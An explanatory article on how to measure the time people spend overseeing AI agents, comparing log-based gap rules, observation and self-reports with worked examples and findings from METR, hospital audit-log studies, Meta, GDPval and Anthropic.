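# How to measure the time people spend overseeing AI systems: logs, observation and self-reports

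## What counts as oversight time

Oversight time is the time a person spends instructing, watching, checking, approving or correcting an AI system. The term matters most for AI agents, which are programs that take a task in ordinary language and carry out many steps alone, such as editing files and running commands, until they finish or need a person's permission to continue. Employers need a figure in minutes to plan staffing around these agents, and regulators need one when they suspect that the person in charge of an automated decision never looked at it. People get these figures from software logs, by watching supervisors work, or by asking them. The results often differ, partly because the methods count different things.

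For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to add an export button to a web application. The numbers below are made up, but the pattern is ordinary. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, and 11 reported switching to another work task while an agent ran.

| Clock | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:04 | The developer writes the instructions | 4 |
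| 10:04–10:34 | The agent works. The developer answers email (28 minutes), glances at the agent's window twice (1) and approves three actions (1) | 30 |
| 10:34–10:40 | The agent has finished, but the developer is still answering email | 6 |
| 10:40–10:49 | The developer reads the result | 9 |
| 10:49–10:54 | The developer corrects a mistake in it | 5 |

Each approval request also held the agent up for three minutes because the developer, busy with email, was slow to notice it. In total, the agent waited nine minutes for decisions that took the developer one minute.

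The elapsed time was 54 minutes, measured from the start of the task to its end whether or not anyone attended to it. Hands-on time, meaning oversight time in which the person is visibly doing something, was 19 minutes, spent writing, approving, reading and correcting. The two glances were background monitoring, which means keeping track of an AI system while doing something else or while leaving no recorded action. Including them brings oversight time to 20 minutes.

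The developer also spent 28 minutes of the run on email, available to the agent but working on something else. Someone who pays the developer to be on call might count those minutes too, and get 48. Each of these totals is correct under its own definition, and a total reported without its definition is of little use.

### The activities

Six activities come up again and again when people supervise agents:

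- Instructing is telling the system what to do and what to leave alone, before or during the run.
- Waiting is time in which the system works and the person can't get on with that task.
- Background monitoring covers glances, half-attention and silent watching.
- Reviewing is reading or testing what the system produced.
- Approving is deciding whether the system may take an action for which it needs permission.
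- Correcting is repairing the result by hand or sending the system back with a new instruction.

*Reading Between the Lines* (2022), an early study of the code-completion tool Copilot, used a finer list of twelve activities. The 21 programmers in the study labelled their own sessions afterwards, and they spent more than half of their task time on activities related to the tool. Six activities are enough for most purposes, though the borders between them need some care.

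Instructing often happens outside the task. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four forms of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its output afterwards. The first two happen before the agent does the work. One developer described a file of base instructions as the most important asset, one that needs constant upkeep. If the developer in the example had spent an hour on such a file and then used it for 60 tasks, this would add one minute of oversight time to each task, which a stopwatch started at 10:00 would miss.

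Waiting is not oversight time in itself, and it may or may not waste the person's time. The developer above lost little by waiting, since the email needed answering anyway. But the people Pu and colleagues interviewed found waits very hard to predict (one said a run might take five seconds or an hour), and those who stayed at the screen often felt they had wasted the time. It makes sense to record waiting separately and to note whether the person could use the time for anything.

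Studies differ on how much people monitor AI agents. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored agents in real time, and when they did, they mostly took a quick look, whereas ten of the 12 people in the study by Pu and colleagues said that they often watch the agent. Task size may explain part of the difference, since Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that their developers could skip monitoring because they handed over small pieces of work. The users of generative AI tools in *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fell in between. They moved on to other work and switched back from time to time for progress checks, which take seconds and which nobody writes down.

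Reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions look alike from outside, but time spent on each should be counted separately. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because an action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the finished code.

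*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) instead defines an "oversight burden" as the cumulative effort to review, validate, repair and integrate what an AI system has made. This definition excludes the four minutes of instruction in the example, but includes the hours of debugging if the export button is found to break on large files the following week. It seems the better measure for judging whether using AI is worthwhile, but it is much harder to collect because more time may need to be added for months after the task is done.

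### A minute may be attentive or not

Time is a poor guide to attention. The nine minutes of reading in the example might have been close checking or distracted scrolling.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a hidden defect and sometimes code that visibly failed. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some saw evidence of it and misread it. In earlier interviews by the same team, one user described long exchanges with an AI system made up mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix what had not worked. A log of such a session would contain plenty of activity even if the user did little checking, while a person who touches nothing for five minutes may be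 reading closely.

Elapsed time is an even weaker sign of attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, the time between a submission and its review grew about 3.5-fold, while their inline comments fell by 22%. In the paper's interpretation, submissions waited longer in a queue and then got less inspection. The longer delay isn't evidence of closer reading, though the drop in comments doesn't prove that people read less.

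This difficulty predates AI agents. In their 2003 paper *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich remarked that without a "mind probe" nobody can tell whether a person steering a robot is concentrating or day-dreaming.

### The purpose decides what to count

Suppose a company expects 120 tasks a day like the export button. At 54 minutes each, counting the gaps, they take 108 hours, or thirteen and a half people working eight-hour days. At 20 minutes each, without the gaps, they take 40 hours, or five people. Both estimates can come from the same task log, so the company has to decide whether a supervisor can work on other tasks during the gaps.

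Olsen and Goodrich give a way to think about it. They call the effort of dealing with a robot interaction effort (IE), and the time it can work acceptably without attention neglect tolerance (NT). The share of a person's time that one robot takes up is then

attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

and the number of robots one person can run, which they call fan-out, is 1 divided by that share. In the example, interaction effort is the 20 minutes of oversight time. The agent ran for 30 minutes, stood still for nine of them and was under the developer's eye for one, which leaves 20 minutes of useful unattended work. Attention demand is 20 / 40, or one half, so one developer could run two such agents at once. Running or supervising several agents in the same period is known as concurrency. Two agents per person gives a finished task every 20 minutes, 24 in an eight-hour day, and five people for 120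 tasks.

Five is probably too few, because the calculation assumes that the developer answers every request immediately and loses nothing when switching between agents. Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember the state of each. If the supervisors have little else to do, the real figure should still be much closer to five than to thirteen and a half, which elapsed time alone would not have shown.

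A team that designs the agent also wants to know how much time the approval prompts add. Removing them saves only one minute of the developer's 20, but it shortens the elapsed time by nine minutes out of 54, about 17%. Elapsed time is the relevant measure if a customer is waiting for the result. If the developer's salary is the main expense, the team should use the developer's time and also consider how the three interruptions affected work on the email. Interruptions can matter a lot to the person interrupted. A practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which "defeats the point of being faster".

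Sometimes the aim is only to find out whether review takes place at all. In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged the claims, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. The total of about 100 hours would be useful for planning staffing, but 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to open a patient's file. Cigna called the description of its system incorrect. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that a federal judge has since let a proposed class action over the system go ahead in part.

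British data protection law treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, describes a recruiting manager who only glances at low-scoring candidates before rejecting them. The regulator counts those rejections as rubber-stamped, even though a person clicked the button. Spending only a second or two per case is strong evidence that nobody weighed the decision, but spending five minutes per case doesn't show that anyone weighed it.

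### Capacity, achievement and demand

It is easy to read too much into a figure for oversight time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) helps to prevent this by distinguishing oversight capacity, demand and achievement. The paper is about AI companies that use AI to do their own research, but the terms fit any workplace. Oversight capacity is the ability to oversee, which requires enough people with enough expertise and the tools to do it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs, and oversight achieved is how much actually happens. The difference between these last two is the oversight gap, which is what ultimately matters.

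The time people spend on oversight is relevant to how much oversight they achieve. Chan and colleagues propose tracking researchers' hours with software partly for that reason, but they note that the software would miss mental effort and any thinking done away from the screen. The 20 minutes in the example are evidence of what the developer did, but not of whether the developer knew the code well enough to catch a subtle fault (capacity) or whether a change of that kind needed ten minutes of checking or sixty (demand).

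If oversight time per task falls from 20 minutes to 10 over a year, the agent may have improved and need less checking. But the company may also have cut staff, or the developers may have got bored. Only the first is good news, and telling it apart from the others requires a measure besides time, such as the number of defects that got past review.

### Logs, observation and self-reports

Logs, or telemetry, are records that software makes automatically of what users and systems do and when. In the example, they would show when the developer sent the instructions, when the developer gave each of the three approvals, and when the agent finished. How much of the time between these events the developer spent working has to be inferred. Analysts often do this with an idle threshold, which is the length of gap after which they assume the person has stopped working on the task. METR (2026), an AI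 evaluation organisation, analysed its own staff's sessions with a coding agent and counted every ten-minute window that contained at least one typed message. The log would not record the developer's glances, so neither rule could detect them.

Observation records behaviour directly. In a time-motion study, an observer, a recording or a piece of software notes what a worker does and for how long. Work sampling takes less effort. An observer notes what workers are doing at random moments and estimates the share of time spent on each activity from its share of the observations. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by METR, researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, with separate labels for prompting an AI system, waiting for it, reviewing its output and idling. An observer would catch both glances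 in the example but would have to infer what the developer was thinking. In a recording, a still screen can mean that the developer is deep in thought or has left the desk. Observation is also labour-intensive, so it often makes sense to observe only a small group, called a calibration sample, and use the results to correct an easier measure taken on everyone.

A self-report is a person's own statement of how long something took or how they divided their time. It directly records only their answer, and the actual time has to be inferred from what they remember and how they understood the question. Some surveys also ask for a counterfactual estimate of how long the task would have taken under other conditions, such as without AI. In a report on one of its own surveys, METR (2026) notes that surveys are cheap and can cover things that don't appear on a screen, but that they have tended to show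 larger productivity gains than field experiments.

Even the simple question of how much time someone spent can be hard to answer. In a second trial by METR (2026), developers recorded their own time on each task, and some said this was difficult because they often worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. The developer with the email had the same problem and could honestly have recorded either 20 minutes or 54.

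## Turning interaction logs into minutes

With a log, the developer would not have to choose between 20 minutes and 54, but whoever analyses the log would. Logs record when events happened but not how long they lasted, so every total in minutes depends on a rule for counting the gaps between entries, and sensible rules can give very different totals.

### One log, four totals

Suppose someone sends an agent six messages, at minutes 0, 3, 4, 21, 23 and 58. The gaps between them are 3, 1, 17, 2 and 35 minutes.

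| Rule | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every gap over 5 minutes | 3 + 1 + 2 | 6 |
| Cap every gap at 5 minutes | 3 + 1 + 5 + 2 + 5 | 16 |
| Count ten-minute windows that contain a message | 0–9, 20–29 and 50–59 | 30 |
| Measure from first message to last | 58 − 0 | 58 |

Researchers use all of these methods in some form. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors*, a study of clinicians at a large American health system, added up the intervals between logged actions and left out any over five minutes. *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) capped each interval at one minute. METR used the ten-minute windows.

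The 6-minute estimate counts only the quick exchanges. It leaves out the entire 17-minute gap, although the person almost certainly spent part of it reading the agent's answer and writing the next message, so it is a low estimate of hands-on time. The 16-minute estimate is usually closer, because capping counts some work around each isolated message. How close it is depends on whether such a message takes about five minutes, which the log can't show.

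The 30 minutes measure something looser, how much of the hour the person was engaged with the agent, allowing for glances and short waits. The 58 minutes are close to the elapsed time, which is what matters to a customer waiting for the result. The person's own time could be longer than 58 minutes. The log records a message when the person sends it, so the 58 minutes exclude the time spent writing the first message and reading the last answer.

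If it's still unclear how to treat long gaps, it makes sense to pick the rule that works against the expected conclusion. A team arguing that oversight takes a lot of time should exclude the gaps, so that it can't be accused of inflating the figure with them. An auditor who suspects rubber-stamping should include them. If the total is still only a few seconds per case, the auditor's finding doesn't depend on the choice of rule.

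The length of the idle threshold matters as much as the choice between dropping and capping. These are the totals for the same six messages:

| Idle threshold | Longer gaps dropped | Longer gaps capped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 5 |
| 5 minutes | 6 | 16 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 26 |
| 20 minutes | 23 | 43 |

Dropping gaps longer than the threshold makes the total jump as the threshold rises. The total is the same at thresholds of 5 and 10 minutes, then increases by 17 minutes once the threshold is high enough to include the 17-minute gap. Capping long gaps at the threshold makes the total increase more smoothly, so a slightly different threshold is less likely to overturn a result.

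If the windows follow the clock, the total depends on when the person starts. Starting at 10:08 instead of 10:00 spreads the same six messages over five windows rather than three, which raises the total from 30 minutes to 50. These differences largely average out over a month of data, but for a single task they can be larger than the effect someone is trying to measure.

### Two agents at once

Suppose the same person runs a second agent during the same hour and sends it messages at minutes 5, 22 and 45. This session also comes to 30 minutes under the window rule (0–9, 20–29 and 40–49), but two of its windows are already in the first session's count. Counting each shared window once gives four windows, or 40 minutes, whereas adding the two sessions' totals gives 60.

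A manager who wants to know how much of the person's day the agents took needs the 40-minute figure. The 60-minute figure can't be one person's time, since all nine messages fall within 58 minutes, but it is useful for questions about the sessions, such as how long someone attends to a typical one (30 minutes). Dividing 60 by 40 gives a simple measure of concurrency, the average number of sessions the person was dealing with in the windows when they were active (1.5). If the sessions belong to different projects and each project has to be charged for its share, the analyst can split the shared windows equally, which gives 20 minutes per project.

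Gap rules also give different totals depending on whether the sessions are merged first. Capping gaps at five minutes gives 16 minutes for the first session and 10 for the second, or 26 in all, but only 22 if all nine messages are first put on one timeline. With dropping, merging raises the total from 6 minutes to 7, because the message to the second agent at minute 5 comes just after a message to the first and extends that burst of activity. An analyst who wants the person's time should merge the timelines before applying any rule, since adding up separate sessions can count the same minute twice.

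### METR's transcript analysis

In February 2026 METR applied the window rule to 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Seven of its technical staff had produced them in January. METR wanted a cheaper alternative to controlled trials, which grow more expensive as working without AI becomes more costly. For each person and each day, the author calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time with AI

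Shared windows counted only once towards the time with AI. To estimate the time without AI, GPT-4o first shortened the transcripts by summarising what the agent did, while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the context would need to produce the successful part of the output. Its instructions were to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

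To check these estimates, METR compared them with 34 made by people. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from only the finished code changes and the task descriptions. On average the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with some larger misses, and the two sets correlated at 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. That is a fairly good match, but the staff were also estimating how long the work would have taken without AI, and nobody timed the same work done that way. METR also did not separately test whether the model could distinguish successful work from failed work.

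The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13, allowing for day-to-day variation. Main agents, which the person deals with directly, can start subagents to do parts of the work in parallel.

| Staff member | Main agents running | Including subagents | Hours a day with Claude Code | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 2.74 | 11.32 | 11.62 |
| B | 1.52 | 1.57 | 4.05 | 6.34 |
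| C | 1.40 | 1.48 | 3.87 | 5.08 |
| D | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.98 | 3.90 |
| E | 1.19 | 1.29 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| F | 1.26 | 1.38 | 3.19 | 3.15 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 2.11 |

People who ran more agents at once tended to have higher factors, partly because when two sessions share a ten-minute window, the numerator includes the work from both while the denominator includes the ten minutes only once. This is fair if the person kept both sessions going in that time, but it makes the factor depend on how many agents someone runs as well as on how much each agent helps. METR doesn't claim that concurrency caused the savings, and it warns that the extra tasks people take on this way may be worth less.

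The 11.32 hours in staff member A's row could include a lot of time spent on other things, because one message every ten minutes is enough to fill a day under the window rule. A often had ten or more terminal windows open and wrote detailed plans that let agents run alone for one to three hours or more. Multiplying the 11.32 hours by the factor gives roughly 130 hours of ordinary engineering work per day. That is possible for someone running several agents, but it is a reason to ask how much of the work anyone needed.

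The highest factor for a single session was 196. A sent two messages asking the agent to assess 23 software tools against a specification, and the model estimated that the work would take a human engineer 785 minutes. For these single-session figures, METR split shared windows equally between sessions, so this one must have been assigned about four minutes. Reading the assessment properly would probably take longer than that alone.

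The gap rule has a large influence on results like these, so a savings factor taken from logs means very little without the rule used to calculate it. If the work in the six-message example would have taken two hours by hand, dropping long gaps gives a savings factor of 20, capping them gives 7.5, counting windows gives 4, and measuring from first message to last gives about 2.

METR's author calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on the true productivity gain, mostly because the estimates of time without AI are probably too high. In most of the 34 comparisons, the model's figure was higher than the human one. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also looked at one transcript at a time, so it missed cases in which a later session undid or repeated the work. The staff are also specialists, so without AI they would have been faster than a generic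 experienced engineer.

Some of the work would also never have happened without AI. In the eight transcripts that one person judged from the finished code, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. A small convenience tool that would take ten hours to build by hand isn't worth ten hours of salary if nobody would have paid for it.

The factor also covers only the part of the day spent with Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with it for four hours at a factor of 4 and then sits in meetings for four hours. The eight-hour day produces 16 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of output, so the overall factor is 2.5. The overall factor could be higher than the coding factor if someone gained even more from AI on other tasks, but METR thinks that unlikely for these seven people.

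On a few days, several of them also estimated how many times faster they had finished that day's Claude Code work than they would have without it. Every estimate was below the calculated average for that person, and most were below the whole 90% confidence interval. This supports the view that the calculated speed-up factors are too high, but it can't show by how much, because the self-estimates are guesses as well.

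The bound seems a reasonable benchmark, though the window rule may overstate the time spent with AI. If a lone message took two minutes and the rule counted ten, the real factor would be higher than the calculated one. The author's reasons for expecting the calculated factor to be too high probably outweigh this effect, but only observing the staff at work could confirm that.

### Evidence from hospital records

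Hospitals have much more experience with this problem. Certified electronic health record systems in the United States must keep an audit log of who views, edits or prints any part of a patient's record. The logs' original purpose was to catch people looking at records they shouldn't see, but researchers now use them to study how long doctors spend at the computer.

*Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies based on these logs. Many relied on ready-made figures from the two largest vendors, Epic and Cerner. Epic stops counting after five seconds without a click or keystroke. Cerner counts time as active if actions come less than 45 seconds apart, or if the user makes more than 15 keystrokes, three mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement in a minute. Researchers who calculated their own figures used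 thresholds of 30 seconds, 45 seconds, one minute, 90 seconds or five minutes, or counted any block of one or five minutes that contained some activity.

As a result, few of the studies are comparable. Of the 58 that reported a duration of active use, only 34 explained how they defined it or cited a paper that did. Among the 17 in which researchers calculated time in the record themselves, five matched another study in both the idle rule and the unit, such as minutes per day or per patient. Because the rules differ, Magon, Helkey and colleagues (2023) set out to convert between researchers' figures and the vendor's in *Creating Conversion Factors from EHR Event Log Data*.

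Only eight of the 102 studies reported any validation. Yet an untested rule can spread widely once it is built into a product. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* used Epic's five-second rule to measure 200,081 physicians. In *Refining Vendor-Defined Measures to Accurately Quantify EHR Workload*, Arndt, Micek and colleagues (2023) point out that neither vendor has published a validation of its method and argue that both methods probably undercount activities such as reading notes. Epic's rule counts at most five seconds when a doctor reads for 30 seconds without touching anything.

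Timestamps in logs are usually accurate. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared logs with an observer's notes for 101 clinic visits, and the times of events such as check-in, login and logoff differed by a minute or less on average. It is harder to determine what happened between two timestamps.

Sinha and colleagues compared the logs of a children's intensive care unit with screen recordings of the same sessions, covering 31 clinicians and 91 working days (one clinician on one day each). The two methods agreed closely on total time logged in. The median was 61 minutes a day from the logs and 63 from the recordings, and the two were within 15 minutes of each other on 83.5% of the days. They differed widely on active time, where the median was 10 minutes a day from the logs, when each gap was capped at one minute, and 47 from the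 recordings.

Some of that difference comes from how generously the researchers defined activity in the recordings. They counted a clinician as inactive only if the inactivity lasted until the system locked the screen, which took five to 15 minutes, so someone who walked off for four minutes and came back counted as active throughout. The true figure therefore probably lies between 10 and 47, but a one-minute cap still seems much too strict for this kind of work.

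Sinha and colleagues nonetheless conclude that log time is a useful stand-in for active time, because total logged-in time had a correlation of 0.95 with active time in the recordings. That is high enough to identify which clinicians use the system most. But logged-in time can't be reported as active minutes, because each logged-in minute corresponded to only about three quarters of a minute of activity, and a correlation doesn't reflect a consistent difference in size.

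At a mental health hospital in Toronto, a research assistant performed ten scripted test runs in a practice copy of Cerner's electronic health record system and compared the stopwatch times with the vendor's figures. *Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases* reports differences of 9% to 60%. Total time in the system and time spent on orders differed by less than 20%, but on one of the three days the figures for writing notes and reading charts differed by 57% to 60%. The paper also cites earlier studies in which logs overestimated time by as much as 43% or underestimated it by as much as 33%.

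Some of the Toronto discrepancies came from how the vendor counted patients, not from idle time. The vendor counted a patient as seen only if the doctor completed certain actions, which distorted every per-patient figure. Minutes of oversight per agent task could be distorted in the same way if the log counts a restarted task as two or leaves out tasks the person abandoned.

Where logs and observation differ widely, the Toronto researchers recommend comparing percentage changes instead of absolute minutes. This works as long as the error stays about the same. If a new tool replaces typing with reading, for example, the log may show less time only because people are typing less.

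A better way to choose the threshold is to observe some of the people whose logs will be analysed. For *Tethered to the EHR*, Arndt, Beasley and colleagues (2017) had a medical student observe 14 family doctors for 63 hours and record their tasks and the length of their pauses. They used those pauses to support a 90-second cutoff, which they applied to three years of logs from 142 doctors. The observer also found that 5.9% of the event assignments had wrongly put billing work under order entry. According to the logs, the doctors spent about 45% of the clinic day in the record system, compared with 40% of the time in the observed sessions. The two figures are close, but they cover different groups and periods, so the difference isn't an error rate.

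Even a well-chosen threshold may not suit every activity. In *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision*, Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues trained software to identify from screen recordings what a clinician was doing and whether they were active. It assigned time to the right task with 94% accuracy on a small test set of 86 minutes of real work. Its estimates of active time were better for looking at test results, where the screen changes visibly, than for writing notes, where it barely changes. They suggest setting thresholds by task. For AI agents, this might mean a short threshold while the person types instructions and a much longer one after the agent delivers a lot of work to read.

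### Review times at Meta and OpenAI

Software companies face a similar problem with code review, in which one engineer checks another's changes before they take effect. Meta (2022) described two measures it uses. "Time In Review" is how long a change waits for a reviewer to act, added up over all rounds of review. "Eyeball Time" is the total time reviewers spend looking at the change.

Meta wanted to shorten the wait for reviews, because engineers whose slowest reviews took longest were the least satisfied. But reviewers pressed to hurry might approve changes without reading them, so the company also tracked Eyeball Time, which should fall if rubber-stamping increased. Tracking both measures is a good idea for AI oversight too, since a team can then shorten the queue and still notice if people stop reading.

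Meta's account doesn't explain how Eyeball Time determines when someone is looking at a change, though, and it doesn't mention eye tracking. It reports that automatic reminders cut average Time In Review by 7%, but gives no figures for Eyeball Time, so readers can't tell whether the safeguard held. At one point it treats shorter Time In Review as proof that engineers spend less time on reviews. But a change can wait two days and take five minutes to read, so shortening the wait doesn't necessarily reduce the time spent reviewing.

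*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used logged review times to estimate whether AI saves experts time overall. In this OpenAI study, experienced professionals judged AI models' work on tasks from 44 occupations. Monitoring software recorded how long each expert took to grade a task the first time they saw it, which averaged 109 minutes. Doing the task unaided took experts an average of 404 minutes, according to self-reports that other experts had checked.

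They then imagined an expert who tries the AI once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R the review time, H the time by hand, and w the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, w was 39%. The model was about 90 times faster than a person, so M is about 4.5 minutes. The total comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working unaided.

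This small gain depends heavily on the 109 minutes of recorded review time. If the window was open but nobody was reading for half of that time, the speed-up would be 1.32. If the software missed reading done elsewhere and the true review time was above about 153 minutes, there would be no gain. Patwardhan and colleagues don't say how the software treated idle time.

Grading for a study also differs from checking work in an office. The experts ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and wrote detailed justifications, which presumably takes longer than deciding whether a single piece is good enough to use. But an expert who will be held responsible for the result may check it more carefully than a grader would. The 109-minute figure is a better basis for a staffing plan than a guess, but the plan should adjust it for these differences.

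### Errors to expect

An open screen that nobody reads makes the total too high. In the intensive care recordings, inactivity before an automatic lockout made up 24% of all logged-in time, and that figure excludes shorter absences. AI agents also produce log entries, so if an analyst counts the agent's actions as activity, a session can look busy while its supervisor is away. Only events that a person caused should count towards that person's time.

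Logs can also undercount time, because they can miss reading done without clicks. Rule and colleagues found concerns about undercounting in 17 of the studies they reviewed and about overcounting in six. Undercounting is a worse problem for oversight than for most work, because careful checking is largely reading. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a trial of AI help with medical notes, counted time from when a clinician clicked into the text until the last keystroke. This sensibly kept telephone calls out of the figures. But if a doctor corrected a word in the first line, then read the rest closely and found nothing else wrong, only the time up to the correction would count.

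This error can also grow over time. As AI output improves, reviewers find less to change, so more of their work is just reading. Logged review time would then fall even if everyone read as carefully as before, and a manager could mistake the fall for time saved or negligence.

The total also leaves out work done in other tools. A developer may test the export button in a browser, look something up or ask a colleague, and none of this appears in the agent's log. METR's analysis left out chat interfaces and every coding agent except Claude Code. In emergency departments, doctors follow several patients at once on a shared display called a trackboard. According to *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*, the activity log can't show how long doctors spend on it, although earlier research found it to be the second largest use of time in the electronic record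 during a shift. Time spent watching a dashboard of several running agents could go unrecorded in the same way, and measuring such background monitoring requires other methods. Even within the agent's own software, a count of typed messages leaves out approvals given with a click.

Finally, some messages logged as human come from agents. In advanced set-ups, one agent starts others and writes their instructions, which may look exactly like something a user typed. METR checked 100 randomly chosen "human" messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if agents had written 3% of the messages, a sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in twenty. Under the window rule, a mislabelled message adds nothing during a busy session but adds ten minutes when the user is inactive, for example at three in the morning.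 Windows that contain a single message, especially outside working hours, are therefore the first to check by hand.

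## What approvals, interruptions and review comments show

Much of the published data on oversight consists only of counts, such as how many requests people approved, how often they interrupted an agent or how many comments they left on a change. No gap rule can turn these counts into minutes. Counts are common because they are easy to collect, since software can record a click without anyone deciding when the work behind it began. Companies also tend to publish totals instead of individual logs to protect their users' privacy.

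### When a count can stand in for time

Counts and minutes are related like this:

oversight time = number of events × average time per event + time that produced no event

In the export button example, the developer's three approvals took one minute out of 20, so the number of approvals is a poor guide to the other 19. If the developer had switched on automatic approval, the count would have dropped from three to zero. Oversight time might have dropped by a minute, or risen because the developer watched the agent more closely.

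A count of approvals, interruptions or review comments can stand in for attention if the groups being compared spend about the same average time on each event and about the same time overseeing without producing one. The software also has to produce events under the same conditions, since an agent that asks more questions will get more answers from equally attentive people.

These conditions can easily fail. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Some had to approve every action, while others first set rules for whole categories, such as never spending money without asking. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but total time, including time setting the rules, wasn't reliably lower. Estimating time from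 prompt counts alone would have shown a saving of about 40%.

### Anthropic's study of agent use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with its models, many of them in Claude Code. The study measures the length of each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

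These figures measure the agent's running time rather than the time a person spends overseeing it. In the export button example, the agent ran for 30 minutes and the developer gave it two minutes of attention. A 45-second turn can also produce something that takes ten minutes to read. Turn length also changes for reasons unrelated to oversight. For example, faster models shorten turns and more ambitious tasks lengthen them. In a later analysis, Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, but that figure doesn't measure oversight time either.

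In the study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic infers that experienced users still oversee Claude but have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and that the interruptions indicate "some form of active monitoring".

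An interruption shows that someone was present at that moment, but not whether anyone was watching during the uninterrupted turns. For example, a user who watches 100 turns closely and stops nine has an interruption rate of 9%. So does a user who answers email, looks at only ten of the 100 turns, and stops nine of those.

People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), which would include someone returning from a break to find the agent stuck. Others had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform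 the agent in about three turns out of 100, and some of those interruptions supply information they forgot to give at the start.

The rate could also rise without anyone watching more closely:

- A new user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request. With automatic approval there is nothing to refuse, so the same correction has to be an interruption.
- Longer turns leave more time for interruptions. Someone who interrupts once per 15 minutes of running time will interrupt 5% of 45-second turns but 9% of 81-second turns.
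- Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic raises this possibility itself, and it also notes that the default settings push new users towards approving each step.
- People who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the tool, and they may have worked differently from the start. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work.

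Wu and colleagues also provide evidence on whether people who grant agents more autonomy check them in other ways. In favour of Anthropic's reading, 57% of the developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Their most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), which is hard to notice without following the work. But developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they didn't use more safeguards. This is some evidence against the idea that they had replaced one kind of checking with another. However, the data are self-reported, and the comparison didn't include how much people watched.

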